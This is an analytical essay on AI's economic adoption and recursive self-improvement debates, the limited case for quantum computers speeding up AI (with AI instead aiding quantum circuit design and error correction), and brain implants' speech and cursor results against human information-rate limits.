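Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades because adoption, not invention, sets the pace. The process has several stages, each with its own limit on speed. New methods, such as large language models, have to become useful products. People and firms then have to decide to use them, and organisations, laws and working habits have to change before the full benefits arrive.

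Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology," but they compare its importance to that of electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect AI to change society gradually even if its abilities continue to advance rapidly. They were therefore puzzled when people who found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing took it as support for the normal-technology view.

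Narayanan's favourite precedent is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced only the steam engine with an electric one, which brought little benefit. The large gains came after they realised that they could send power wherever they needed it, and so arrange the machines around the flow of work. That took 40 years and required new ways of training, hiring and managing workers. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan says this kind of reorganisation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

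He adds evidence that AI's reliability has lagged behind its accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might always succeed on the same 70%, so a company could give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three attempts out of ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score, so Narayanan's team measured agents' consistency, their robustness to small changes, their ability to recognise their own mistakes, and how harmful their failures were. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

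Other evidence for slow adoption is older or less direct. Narayanan's 2025 slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed the journalist Derek Thompson's agreement that the economy so far looks as it would if AI were a normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This is good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but weak evidence about the next ten years, because an exponential trend that starts small also barely affects national averages at first.

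Scott Alexander, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the essay hardly discusses recursive self-improvement, which he considers the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems, though they concede that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In his keynote, Narayanan says that a model that tried thousands of small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked would be doing an old kind of automated search, which is entirely different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI. He warns that companies could announce either as self-improvement.

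Adoption limits also apply unevenly, because an AI company that uses its own systems for research does not need to wait for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt them. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists lawsuits, regulation and old computer systems among the obstacles to deployment, but describes them as slowing the automation of the economy more than the improvement of the models. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. So an acceleration inside a few companies could create serious dangers long before it changed most people's jobs.

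In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the views that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. The case for slow adoption bears mostly on the third view, so a reader could accept it entirely and still expect the first two to prove true.

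### Forecasts of inevitable acceleration

Forecasts of unstoppable acceleration have a poor record. Adams calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, find that such forecasts commonly extend an exponential trend in one technology to technology in general and present the result as inevitable. In 1983, for instance, Vinge was more confident that the singularity would come than about how, and considered the means unimportant.

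Failed predictions of when the singularity would arrive do not refute the idea itself. People predicted flying machines too early many times before somebody built one. But the failures do show that an exponential trend is not enough to establish when a transformation will come, or that it must come. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who calls the singularity inevitable has to show that machines can be truly intelligent, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that growth will stay exponential. They believe technical expertise alone cannot settle any of these.

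Surveys of experts can also be biased. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the trend arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys instead. Fisher and Severini object that people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer such surveys. Only 31% of those invited to the surveys Bostrom used replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run. This could have biased the predicted dates, but it does not show whether the true date is earlier or later.

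This objection allows that progress may accelerate, even without limit, but holds that nobody can know this to be inevitable. It applies equally to sceptics who treat an S-curve as a law of nature. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly criticises a story that makes technical advance "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature", and blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate.

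Fisher and Severini add that if human-level AI does become unavoidable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Companies and governments that expect a decisive technology have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, and their spending speeds up its development. A government that does not believe this AI is inevitable has more reason to try to influence what those competitors build, and how quickly.

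## Does quantum computing speed up AI?

Quantum computers can help build AI, as the convergence view requires, only if AI depends on calculations that they speed up. Their largest gains come on problems with a hidden pattern that interference can bring out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could use such a pattern to split a number into primes, a task whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. For example, when the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders repeat every four steps: 7, 4, 13, 1. Half of four is two, and the numbers on either side of 7² are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer cannot find the length of the repeat in any reasonable time. A quantum computer can combine a vast number of powers in one state and make the amplitudes of the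 wrong lengths cancel out.

The work needed to factor a number with Shor's method grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, while with the best known ordinary methods it grows almost exponentially. Nobody has proved that a fast ordinary method is impossible, but *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts the long failure to find one as strong evidence that none exists.

The other large gain is in simulating molecules. If a molecule's electrons can occupy 100 positions, each filled or empty, describing them may take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, more than any ordinary computer can store. A quantum computer can represent them with about 100 logical qubits, because qubits obey the same laws as electrons, and can then simulate how the molecule changes over time. But researchers believe that finding the molecule's lowest-energy state, which chemists often want, is hard in general even for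 a quantum computer.

### Why a quadratic gain is often too small

Most problems have no such pattern. For these, the general tool is a search method that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. Suppose one of N items is the right one, and the only way to recognise it is to check it. The quantum computer starts with the same small amplitude, 1/√N, on every item. Each step raises the right item's amplitude by up to 2/√N, so about 0.79 × √N steps bring it close to 1. For a million items, that takes about 785 steps, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 checks on average.

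This gain is quadratic, meaning that the number of steps falls to its square root, and a slow machine can easily waste it. Error correction makes every logical step slow. Suppose that an ordinary machine makes 10¹⁴ checks a second, roughly what a large graphics processor could manage if the checks were very simple, and a quantum machine makes 10⁴. Leaving out the small constants, they finish together when

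N / 10¹⁴ = √N / 10⁴

This gives √N = 10¹⁰ and N = 10²⁰, and both machines need a million seconds, or about 12 days. The ordinary machine is faster on every smaller problem. The break-even time is the ordinary machine's speed divided by the square of the quantum machine's speed, so a quantum machine ten times as fast would break even a hundred times sooner.

A steeper speed-up gives a very different result. The table uses the same two speeds, but its last row assumes a quantum method whose steps grow with the cube of the number of bits, on a problem where ordinary computers can do no better than try every possibility.

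| Speed-up | Quantum steps replacing N ordinary ones | Break-even time | Ordinary time for what the quantum machine does in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | √N | 12 days | 13 seconds |
| Quartic | fourth root of N | 0.2 seconds | 530 million years |
| Exponential | (log₂ N)³ | 13 seconds | about 10⁷⁸ years |

Even past the break-even point, the quadratic gain grows slowly. A search that takes a quantum computer a year would take the ordinary machine 32 years, but 32 ordinary machines could also finish it in a year. Adding quantum computers helps less than adding ordinary ones, because a hundred quantum computers shorten the search only tenfold.

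*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) reached a similar conclusion under assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. It found that quadratic speedups had poor prospects with the error-correcting codes of the time, while quartic speedups had much better prospects. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) applied the test of break-even time and problem size to many proposed uses, and found that a wide range of popular ones would need much better algorithms to give a practical advantage. A workshop report, *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), adds that quantum hardware will probably never perform elementary operations faster than ordinary chips, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

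### Machine learning on a quantum computer

Training an AI model involves little blind searching. After each batch of examples, software calculates the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Researchers in quantum machine learning therefore had to look for speedups in this kind of arithmetic, and they seemed to have found one in 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum method for solving systems of linear equations, now known as HHL. For certain systems, its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations, an exponential speedup.

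The hardest condition to meet is that the data must already be in the quantum computer. The amplitudes of 40 qubits can hold a trillion numbers, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. But unless the numbers follow a simple rule, loading them takes about a trillion operations, or more than three years at 10⁴ operations a second. Measuring the result gives only 40 bits and destroys the state, so the data must be loaded again for the next run. HHL produces a state that encodes the solution, not a list of a trillion answers, so it helps only when someone wants a few summary figures.

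Other researchers tried circuits with adjustable gates, which an ordinary computer tunes much as it tunes the weights of a neural network. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed that for a broad class of such circuits the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Physicists call this a barren plateau, because the function being minimized is almost everywhere too flat to guide the tuning. Measurements on a quantum computer are random, so estimating an average takes many runs of the circuit, and estimating a gradient half as large takes four times as many. If the gradient halves with each extra qubit, adding twenty qubits multiplies the number of runs by about a trillion. Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the structure that lets the common ones do so usually also lets an ordinary computer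 simulate them, at least once a quantum device has supplied some initial data.

Several supposed gains have also disappeared because someone found a better ordinary method. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one. It relied on a special data structure for loading customers' ratings. Two years later Ewin Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer draw random samples of the ratings and use them to make recommendations almost as quickly. Others soon extended the method to more problems in machine learning. The ordinary versions are often too slow in practice, but the exponential gap had come from an assumption about how the data was loaded, not from quantum mechanics.

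The best recent result in favour of a speedup comes from Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues at Google. In 2025 they showed that some generative models (models that learn to produce new examples like those they have seen) built from quantum circuits can be trained efficiently, without barren plateaus, even though ordinary computers cannot efficiently imitate their output. On a 68-qubit superconducting processor, they trained models to reproduce probability distributions that are out of reach for ordinary computers, and to find shorter circuits for simulating physical systems. This answers the objection that any trainable quantum model must be easy to simulate. But the distributions themselves came from quantum circuits, and nobody has shown that English text, photographs or computer code have a structure that suits such a model better than an ordinary neural network.

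Companies that sell quantum computers are more hopeful. Quantinuum's *Quantum Computers Will Make AI Better* describes representing words as lists of complex numbers, instead of the real numbers that ordinary language models use. Lists of complex numbers correspond naturally to quantum states, so a quantum computer can process language in this form. To have an advantage, the quantum version would have to learn some task faster, or from less data, than a large ordinary model.

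### The machines of 2026

Quantum hardware has improved much faster than the case for quantum machine learning has. In October 2026, Quantinuum, which builds computers out of electrically charged atoms, set a record for keeping a logical qubit intact. Its Helios machine has 98 physical qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that stored one logical qubit in three sizes of the same error-correcting code and repeatedly checked it for errors. The code distance in the table measures a code's redundancy. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors.

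| Code distance | Physical qubits, including those used for checking | Runs of 20 cycles | Failed runs | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Each step up in code distance cut errors about twelvefold. Error correction is meant to do this, but extra qubits also add chances of failure, so they help only if each one is reliable enough. The comparable figure for Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip, is 772 errors per million cycles, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. The Helios figure is based on three failures, and its error bars run from about three to nine per million. Even at the upper end, Helios's error rate would be more than eighty times lower than Willow's.

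Storing information is easier than calculating with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) cites a report that operations between two logical qubits went wrong roughly seven times in 100,000, about ten times as often as storage. Part of this gap comes from the size of the code. Helios had too few qubits to test such operations at distance 7, so the figure is for distance 5, where storage alone produced about four errors per 100,000 cycles. Lavasani and colleagues also tested only operations that ordinary computers can simulate easily. They had yet to show that T gates, which a full quantum computer also needs, become more reliable with distance in the same way.

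Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would require about 30,000 physical qubits on its kind of machine, compared with about 900,000 on a superconducting one. By simple extrapolation, reaching that error rate would take about six more steps up in code distance, each cutting the error rate another twelvefold, but measurements so far cover only three distances.

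Helios is also slow. Lavasani and colleagues describe software that interprets a round of error checks in half a millisecond or less, which they say is ten times faster than Helios produces them, so a cycle must last several milliseconds. At 200 cycles a second, a quantum search would need about 79 years to break even with the ordinary machine above, even if each search step took only one cycle. Superconducting chips run a cycle in about a microsecond, so they remain serious competitors despite their higher error rates.

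Complete calculations are at an earlier stage. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (March 2026), Perlin, He and colleagues from Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two algorithms on Quantinuum's machines using only fault-tolerant parts. In such parts, a single fault cannot spread into an error that the code cannot correct. One algorithm was HHL, applied to a toy version of an equation from physics, and the other was QAOA, which looks for good solutions to an optimisation problem by alternating between steps that favour better candidates and steps that mix them. Adding more rounds of QAOA improved the answers on five and six logical qubits, even though the longer circuits had more chances to fail. With up to eight logical qubits, the error-corrected circuits did about as well as the same circuits without error correction, and with twelve they still beat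 random guessing. The runs show that the parts work together, though a laptop could solve the same problems.

A quantum computer must also correct errors during a calculation, because some later steps depend on earlier results. Quantinuum (2026) announced on 2 December a calculation on Helios in which Nvidia graphics processors interpreted, or decoded, the error checks in real time. At seven points in the circuit, the next operation depended on a measurement, which gave 128 possible paths, and the decoded result arrived in time at each point. In a separate test, this decoding cut the error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, which is still about one error every 140 layers. The company plans to build a fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, in 2029.

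The boldest claim about calculation comes from IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago. In July they announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes and, they said, would take the leading methods on ordinary computers an infeasible time. The task was to draw samples from the output of a complicated circuit. These logical qubits differ from the one that Helios stored, because a few extra qubits detect errors but do not repair them, and the experimenters discard every run in which an error is detected. In an earlier 70-qubit experiment of the same type, only 0.10% of the runs were kept. The method's advantage is that it guarantees a minimum quality for the samples. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports a fidelity of at least 0.349 for a 64-qubit version, where 1 would be perfect.

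Researchers soon computed the exact probability of every sample from the announced 70-qubit run on ordinary computers. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then reproduced the 64-qubit calculation and the earlier 70-qubit one on eight graphics processors. For the 64-qubit circuit, they drew the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and guaranteed a fidelity of at least 0.908. They found that the checks used to verify the experiment also make it easier to simulate. T gates make a circuit hard to simulate, but the experimenters can place them only where they do not affect the checks, mostly near the end of the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the difficulty of simulation.

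Google made its first claim of this type in 2019, when its 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds on a task that, by the best available estimate, would take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. Here too, ordinary machines eventually did the task faster and better. More recently, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, used 61 qubits and estimated that computing a single amplitude on an ordinary computer would take about 10²² operations. A lasting advantage on such a task would prove that quantum computers can do something ordinary ones cannot, but sampling from random circuits has no known use in training AI.

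Useful work requires much longer calculations than the few thousand operations used in sampling experiments. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts early practical gains, such as random numbers that anyone can certify, from a million to a billion operations, and broad gains in chemistry, materials and optimisation from a billion to a trillion. QuEra (2026), which builds neutral-atom computers, plans a machine capable of a million reliable operations in 2028 and one capable of a billion, with more than 1,000 logical qubits, in 2028 or 2029. If QuEra meets these dates, its machines will reach, at most, the bottom of the range where broad gains in chemistry are expected.

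### AI in the quantum laboratory

AI already helps with each of these obstacles. The software that identifies errors, called a decoder, has to recognise patterns, and neural networks seem well suited to that. Lavasani and colleagues trained two of them entirely on simulated data and compared them with two conventional decoders on the Helios record:

| Decoder | Method | Failed runs at distance 5 | Failed runs at distance 7 |
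|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | conventional search | 17 | 3 |
| Frontier | conventional, pruned search | 18 | 3 |
| Convolutional network | neural network | 37 | 3 |
| Round-token transformer | neural network | 29 | 5 |

The neural networks were fast enough to use during a calculation, but at distance 5 they failed more often. Frontier was as accurate as Tesseract, and it kept pace with the machine when the team fed it the recorded data one round at a time. So AI did not make the Helios record possible, but it has done more elsewhere. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026), a neural-network decoder that Harvard researchers described in April cut error rates by a factor of up to 17 compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster. The $12 million will pay for AI models that learn which errors matter most for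 a given scientific problem.

Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* describes an earlier test of real-time decoding on Helios in which Nvidia's chips ran a conventional algorithm rather than AI. The AI industry still helped, because its demand for graphics processors has paid for much of their improvement.

In October 2026, researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plain-language descriptions of eight circuits that useful quantum algorithms would need. *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own, using a program that checked and scored each design. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1 and account for most of the computing resources needed under error correction. Claude lowered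 this score by factors ranging from 4.1 to more than 9,100, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*.

The largest figure comes from a decoder inside a proposed optimisation algorithm. Its qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79, so its gates must have fallen by a factor of roughly 115. Lupa.cz's *Kvantové počítače*, a Czech news round-up, attributes the gains to new algorithm structures, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing their whole history, rather than to improving individual gates. Claude did the most demanding piece, a step in breaking elliptic-curve encryption, in a single 53-hour run. The new design uses 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier one but 12% more qubits.

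Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* notes that earlier designs for this step used fewer gates than that small one but many more qubits. In another of the circuits, Claude reduced a reserve of temporary qubits from 665 to 19 by letting the circuit fail on about one input in ten thousand. None of the designs has run on a quantum computer. People had also made larger reductions without AI, but over longer periods. Between 2017 and 2025, many research groups reduced the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco, a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms in an enzyme that bacteria use to make fertiliser from air, from about 50 trillion to about 340 million. That is a factor of nearly 150,000. The October work is new because one model did in days what used to take specialists months.

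AI does well here because a program can check the results, which fits Narayanan's argument about automation. Checking an arbitrary quantum circuit is intractable on an ordinary computer above about 40 qubits. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. Many of the most demanding parts of quantum algorithms only do arithmetic. If the input to such a part is a definite string of 0s and 1s, every step gives another definite string, perhaps with a changed phase (the direction of its amplitude). An ordinary computer can therefore track the string with one bit per qubit and one number for the phase. A circuit that passes 102,400 random tests without an error almost certainly fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and this also limits the error when the input is a quantum combination of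 strings.

Because solutions can be checked quickly, outsiders can take part. In a public contest earlier in 2026, more than 100 people, most of them with no background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to cut the gate count of a code-breaking circuit by roughly half. Khattar and colleagues at Google have since prepared a competition with $150,000 in prizes for circuits that simulate fusion fuel and molecules. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) have an agent build the checker too, then test it on deliberately broken solutions before anyone searches for a real one.

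Other AI systems have produced similar savings. CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs* reports that the company's agents reduced the estimated computation for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8 and its memory from 5,650 to 4,338 logical qubits, still about four times as many as QuEra plans for 2029. The same agents reduced the computation for one version of Grover's search by a factor of 2.57. If its running time fell in proportion, the break-even point in the earlier example would drop from 12 days to less than two, but it would still be far behind classical computers on small problems. In November, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to reduce the computation needed to break a standard encryption key.

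AI has also begun to help with quantum computers. IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* describes a search guided by language models that found 465 candidates for new error-correcting codes. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, reports that Claude wrote software that restores a failed laser system in QuEra's machines within seconds. These advances are smaller than a 9,100-fold saving, but they concern existing equipment.

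### The way back to AI

AI currently helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI. None of the 2026 experiments trained or ran an AI model faster than ordinary chips could, and theory gives no strong reason to expect quantum computers to directly speed up the arithmetic done in AI data centres. In the coupled-growth model, one-way help from AI to quantum computing does not raise AI's long-run growth rate. Quantum computing could still help AI in return, though indirectly, if quantum simulations lead to better materials for ordinary chips.

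Each stage of this route takes time. The companies' own plans put the first suitable quantum computers in 2028 or 2029. The simulations then have to find something that chemists, ordinary computers and AI models trained on existing data would have missed. At Helios's pace, running 340 million Toffoli gates one after another would take about 20 days even if each needed only one cycle, and finding a new material means simulating many candidates. After that, somebody has to make the material, test it and fit it into a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps.

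The last stage, adoption by industry, is usually the longest. Chip makers began looking seriously in the 1990s for a replacement for silicon dioxide, the insulator in transistors. Intel didn't sell processors with a hafnium-based insulator until 2007, although chemists already knew hafnium compounds. Researchers made the first transistors from carbon nanotubes, Kurzweil's favourite successor to silicon, in 1998, but mainstream processors still don't use them. If a quantum computer found a good material in about 2031 and the industry needed ten years to adopt it, AI would benefit in the early 2040s. One cycle of this loop would therefore take more than a decade, whereas AI companies can improve their training methods in months.

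AI could bring the first stage forward by finding circuits that need fewer gates, since a circuit with a tenth of the gates can run on an earlier, less reliable machine. It could also speed up the work in laboratories and factories, though the material would still have to survive years of use. But better AI also weakens the case for using quantum computers to find materials, because AI models can predict the properties of many materials without them. Quantum computers could still supply very accurate results for a few difficult molecules, and AI models could learn from those results. That would make AI better at chemistry soon after the first large quantum computers are built, but it would not make AI better at AI research.

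A new algorithm could change this assessment faster than any new material. So far, AI agents have mostly reduced the computing resources that known quantum algorithms need. If an agent found a quantum method that gave at least a quartic speedup on some compute-intensive part of training, without first loading trillions of numbers, quantum computers could speed up AI as soon as large enough machines existed.

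## Do neural interfaces add to human or machine intelligence?

Neural interfaces have improved greatly since 2023, but they benefit only people who have lost the ability to speak or move. Kurzweil's merger and the convergence view depend on interfaces that make healthy people think or work better.

### From electrodes to words

Casey Harrell, an American with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, has used a speech implant at home for almost two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the mouth and throat. The electrodes pick up the brief voltage spikes that nearby nerve cells produce when they fire, and wires through the skull carry the signals to computers on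 a cart.

Harrell then tries to speak, although his muscles are too weak to make the words intelligible. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each English phoneme, a unit of sound such as the "b" in "bat". A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits those estimates. The words appear on a screen as he tries to say them, and the computer can read them aloud in a voice built from old recordings of him.

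The language model uses context to make up for noisy signals, as a listener does on a bad phone line, but its mistakes also come out as fluent English. Harrell rated one such sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct".

Cursor control works similarly. When Harrell imagines moving his right hand, one decoder turns the neural activity into a direction and speed. Another detects an imagined squeeze and treats it as a click. The signals drift from day to day, so the software has to keep adjusting.

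In all these cases the implant reads commands to muscles, a small part of what goes on in a brain. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Neuralink's device needs a deliberate effort to speak or move and doesn't pick up stray thoughts or memories. But Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes an experiment in which four people with paralysis only had to think a sentence for it to appear on a screen.

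### Results from patients

Harrell's experience is strong evidence that an implant can work outside a laboratory. He used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. By his own ratings, the software got 53% of his 183,060 sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, it got more than 99% of words right when he voiced them at about 31 words a minute, but 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50. These results come from one man, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment.

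Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits entirely under the skin, which makes it easier to live with. The company implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which is compiled from the company's announcements. By late November 2026, the company counted more than 30. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that US regulators had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study used to decide whether a device can be sold.

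Most participants control a cursor. Researchers usually measure their performance in bits per second, using a grid in which one square lights up at a time. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct click counts as ten bits and each wrong click cancels a correct one, so 60 more correct clicks than wrong ones in a minute equals ten bits per second. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and several of its participants have reached that range. Harrell reached 2.9, though his electrodes are in the brain's speech area.

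In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and said this beat most able-bodied people. This is the closest any of the trials has come to enhancement, because a paralysed person did better at a task than a typical healthy one. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), from a Polish technology site, warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring rules. The margin over the mouse is also small, and pointing at squares is a narrow skill.

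Neuralink has accumulated more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, most of them without labels showing what the person intended. It trained neural networks to find patterns in them, much as language models learn from unlabelled text, and to make drifting signals steadier. Some participants could then calibrate their decoders for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* also reports that a model trained on one participant outperformed another participant's usual decoder with 99% of its weights unchanged. If that holds for more people, a new patient could start with a decoder that already mostly works.

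Neuralink's speech results are newer and rest on less evidence. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong and the same vocabulary size as Harrell's. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news item from 凤凰网, reports that the trial plans to recruit about six people. Its main measure is the number of medical complications in the first year, and speech is a secondary measure. The company did not disclose what speaking task produced the 75 words a minute, and the figure could be lower in daily use.

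Neuralink's rivals make different compromises between safety and signal detail. The Ukrainian report *Прорив від Neuralink* (РБК-Україна) explains that Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but mostly limits users to simple choices and clicks. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* reports that Paradromics, whose electrodes go into the tissue as Neuralink's do, has begun its own speech trial with a woman in Michigan.

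All of these devices restore lost functions. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies in people, one for quadriplegia and one for severe speech impairment, and a planned study for severe vision loss. Nobody has shown that an implant raises the abilities of a healthy person, and nobody has really tried, because few ethics committees would approve brain surgery on someone who doesn't need it. The lack of evidence therefore reveals little about what implants could eventually do.

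Decoders that work without surgery can be tested on healthy people. Meta has developed one, which it described again in June 2026 in *From Brain Waves to Words*. For the first version, from 2025, volunteers typed on a keyboard while a large machine recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. The decoder got about a third of the characters wrong, so the keyboard was the better interface for these volunteers.

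### Is human output too slow?

Musk argues that even healthy people need implants. Computers exchange billions of bits per second, but people can communicate far less by hand or voice. According to Scientific American, he calls this gap the "bandwidth problem". He says it will make people irrelevant to AI as AI becomes more capable, unless a much faster connection lets them merge with it and direct it as part of themselves. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that the output of Neuralink's first product "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", in a post that El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reproduces. Neuralink has published no figure or date to support this.

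The present results can be compared with ordinary speech in bits per second. English carries roughly one bit per character, since context makes most letters easy to guess, or about 6 bits per word with the space. At 75 words a minute, that is 450 bits a minute, or 7.5 bits per second. The last column below does not correct for errors.

| Way of producing words | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
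|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined typing (academic trial) | 22 | 1.6% | 2.2 |
| Implant, one letter per imagined finger (Neuralink) | up to 40 | not given | 4.0 |
| Implant, silent speech (Harrell, copying test) | 50 | 3.5% | 5.0 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | 23.8% | 6.2 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Neuralink, 2026) | 75 | 5.8% | 7.5 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | | 12 |
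| Conversation | about 150 | | 15 |

The first row comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The best implant is about half as fast as conversation, so a healthy person with one would still communicate faster by talking. Accuracy has improved faster than speed, with errors falling from almost one word in four in 2023 to about one in seventeen.

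The trend could continue past 150 words a minute, but how far depends on whether speech or thought is the limiting factor. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that it is thought. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, speaking, memorising digits and playing video games, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

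One of their examples is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The Transmitter reports that Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, did this in 12.78 seconds in 2023. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing about 65 bits. Cherry spent roughly 5.5 seconds looking at the cube, so he took in about 12 bits per second. His hands were idle while he memorised, so finger speed can't explain the figure.

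If Zheng and Meister are right, the speed of human thought would limit how much people gain from a faster interface. To communicate ten times faster than in conversation, someone would have to compose 1,500 words a minute, or a long novel every hour. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not overcome this limit.

### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

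Zheng and Meister count only information that changes the result of a task, so pressing a key harder than necessary adds nothing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that including processes the body performs without conscious control, such as walking, could give much higher rates. He nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, estimates that controlling posture alone takes about 465 bits per second (Angle, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). These objections matter a lot for steering a robotic body smoothly, but much less for Musk's argument, which concerns thoughts and instructions.

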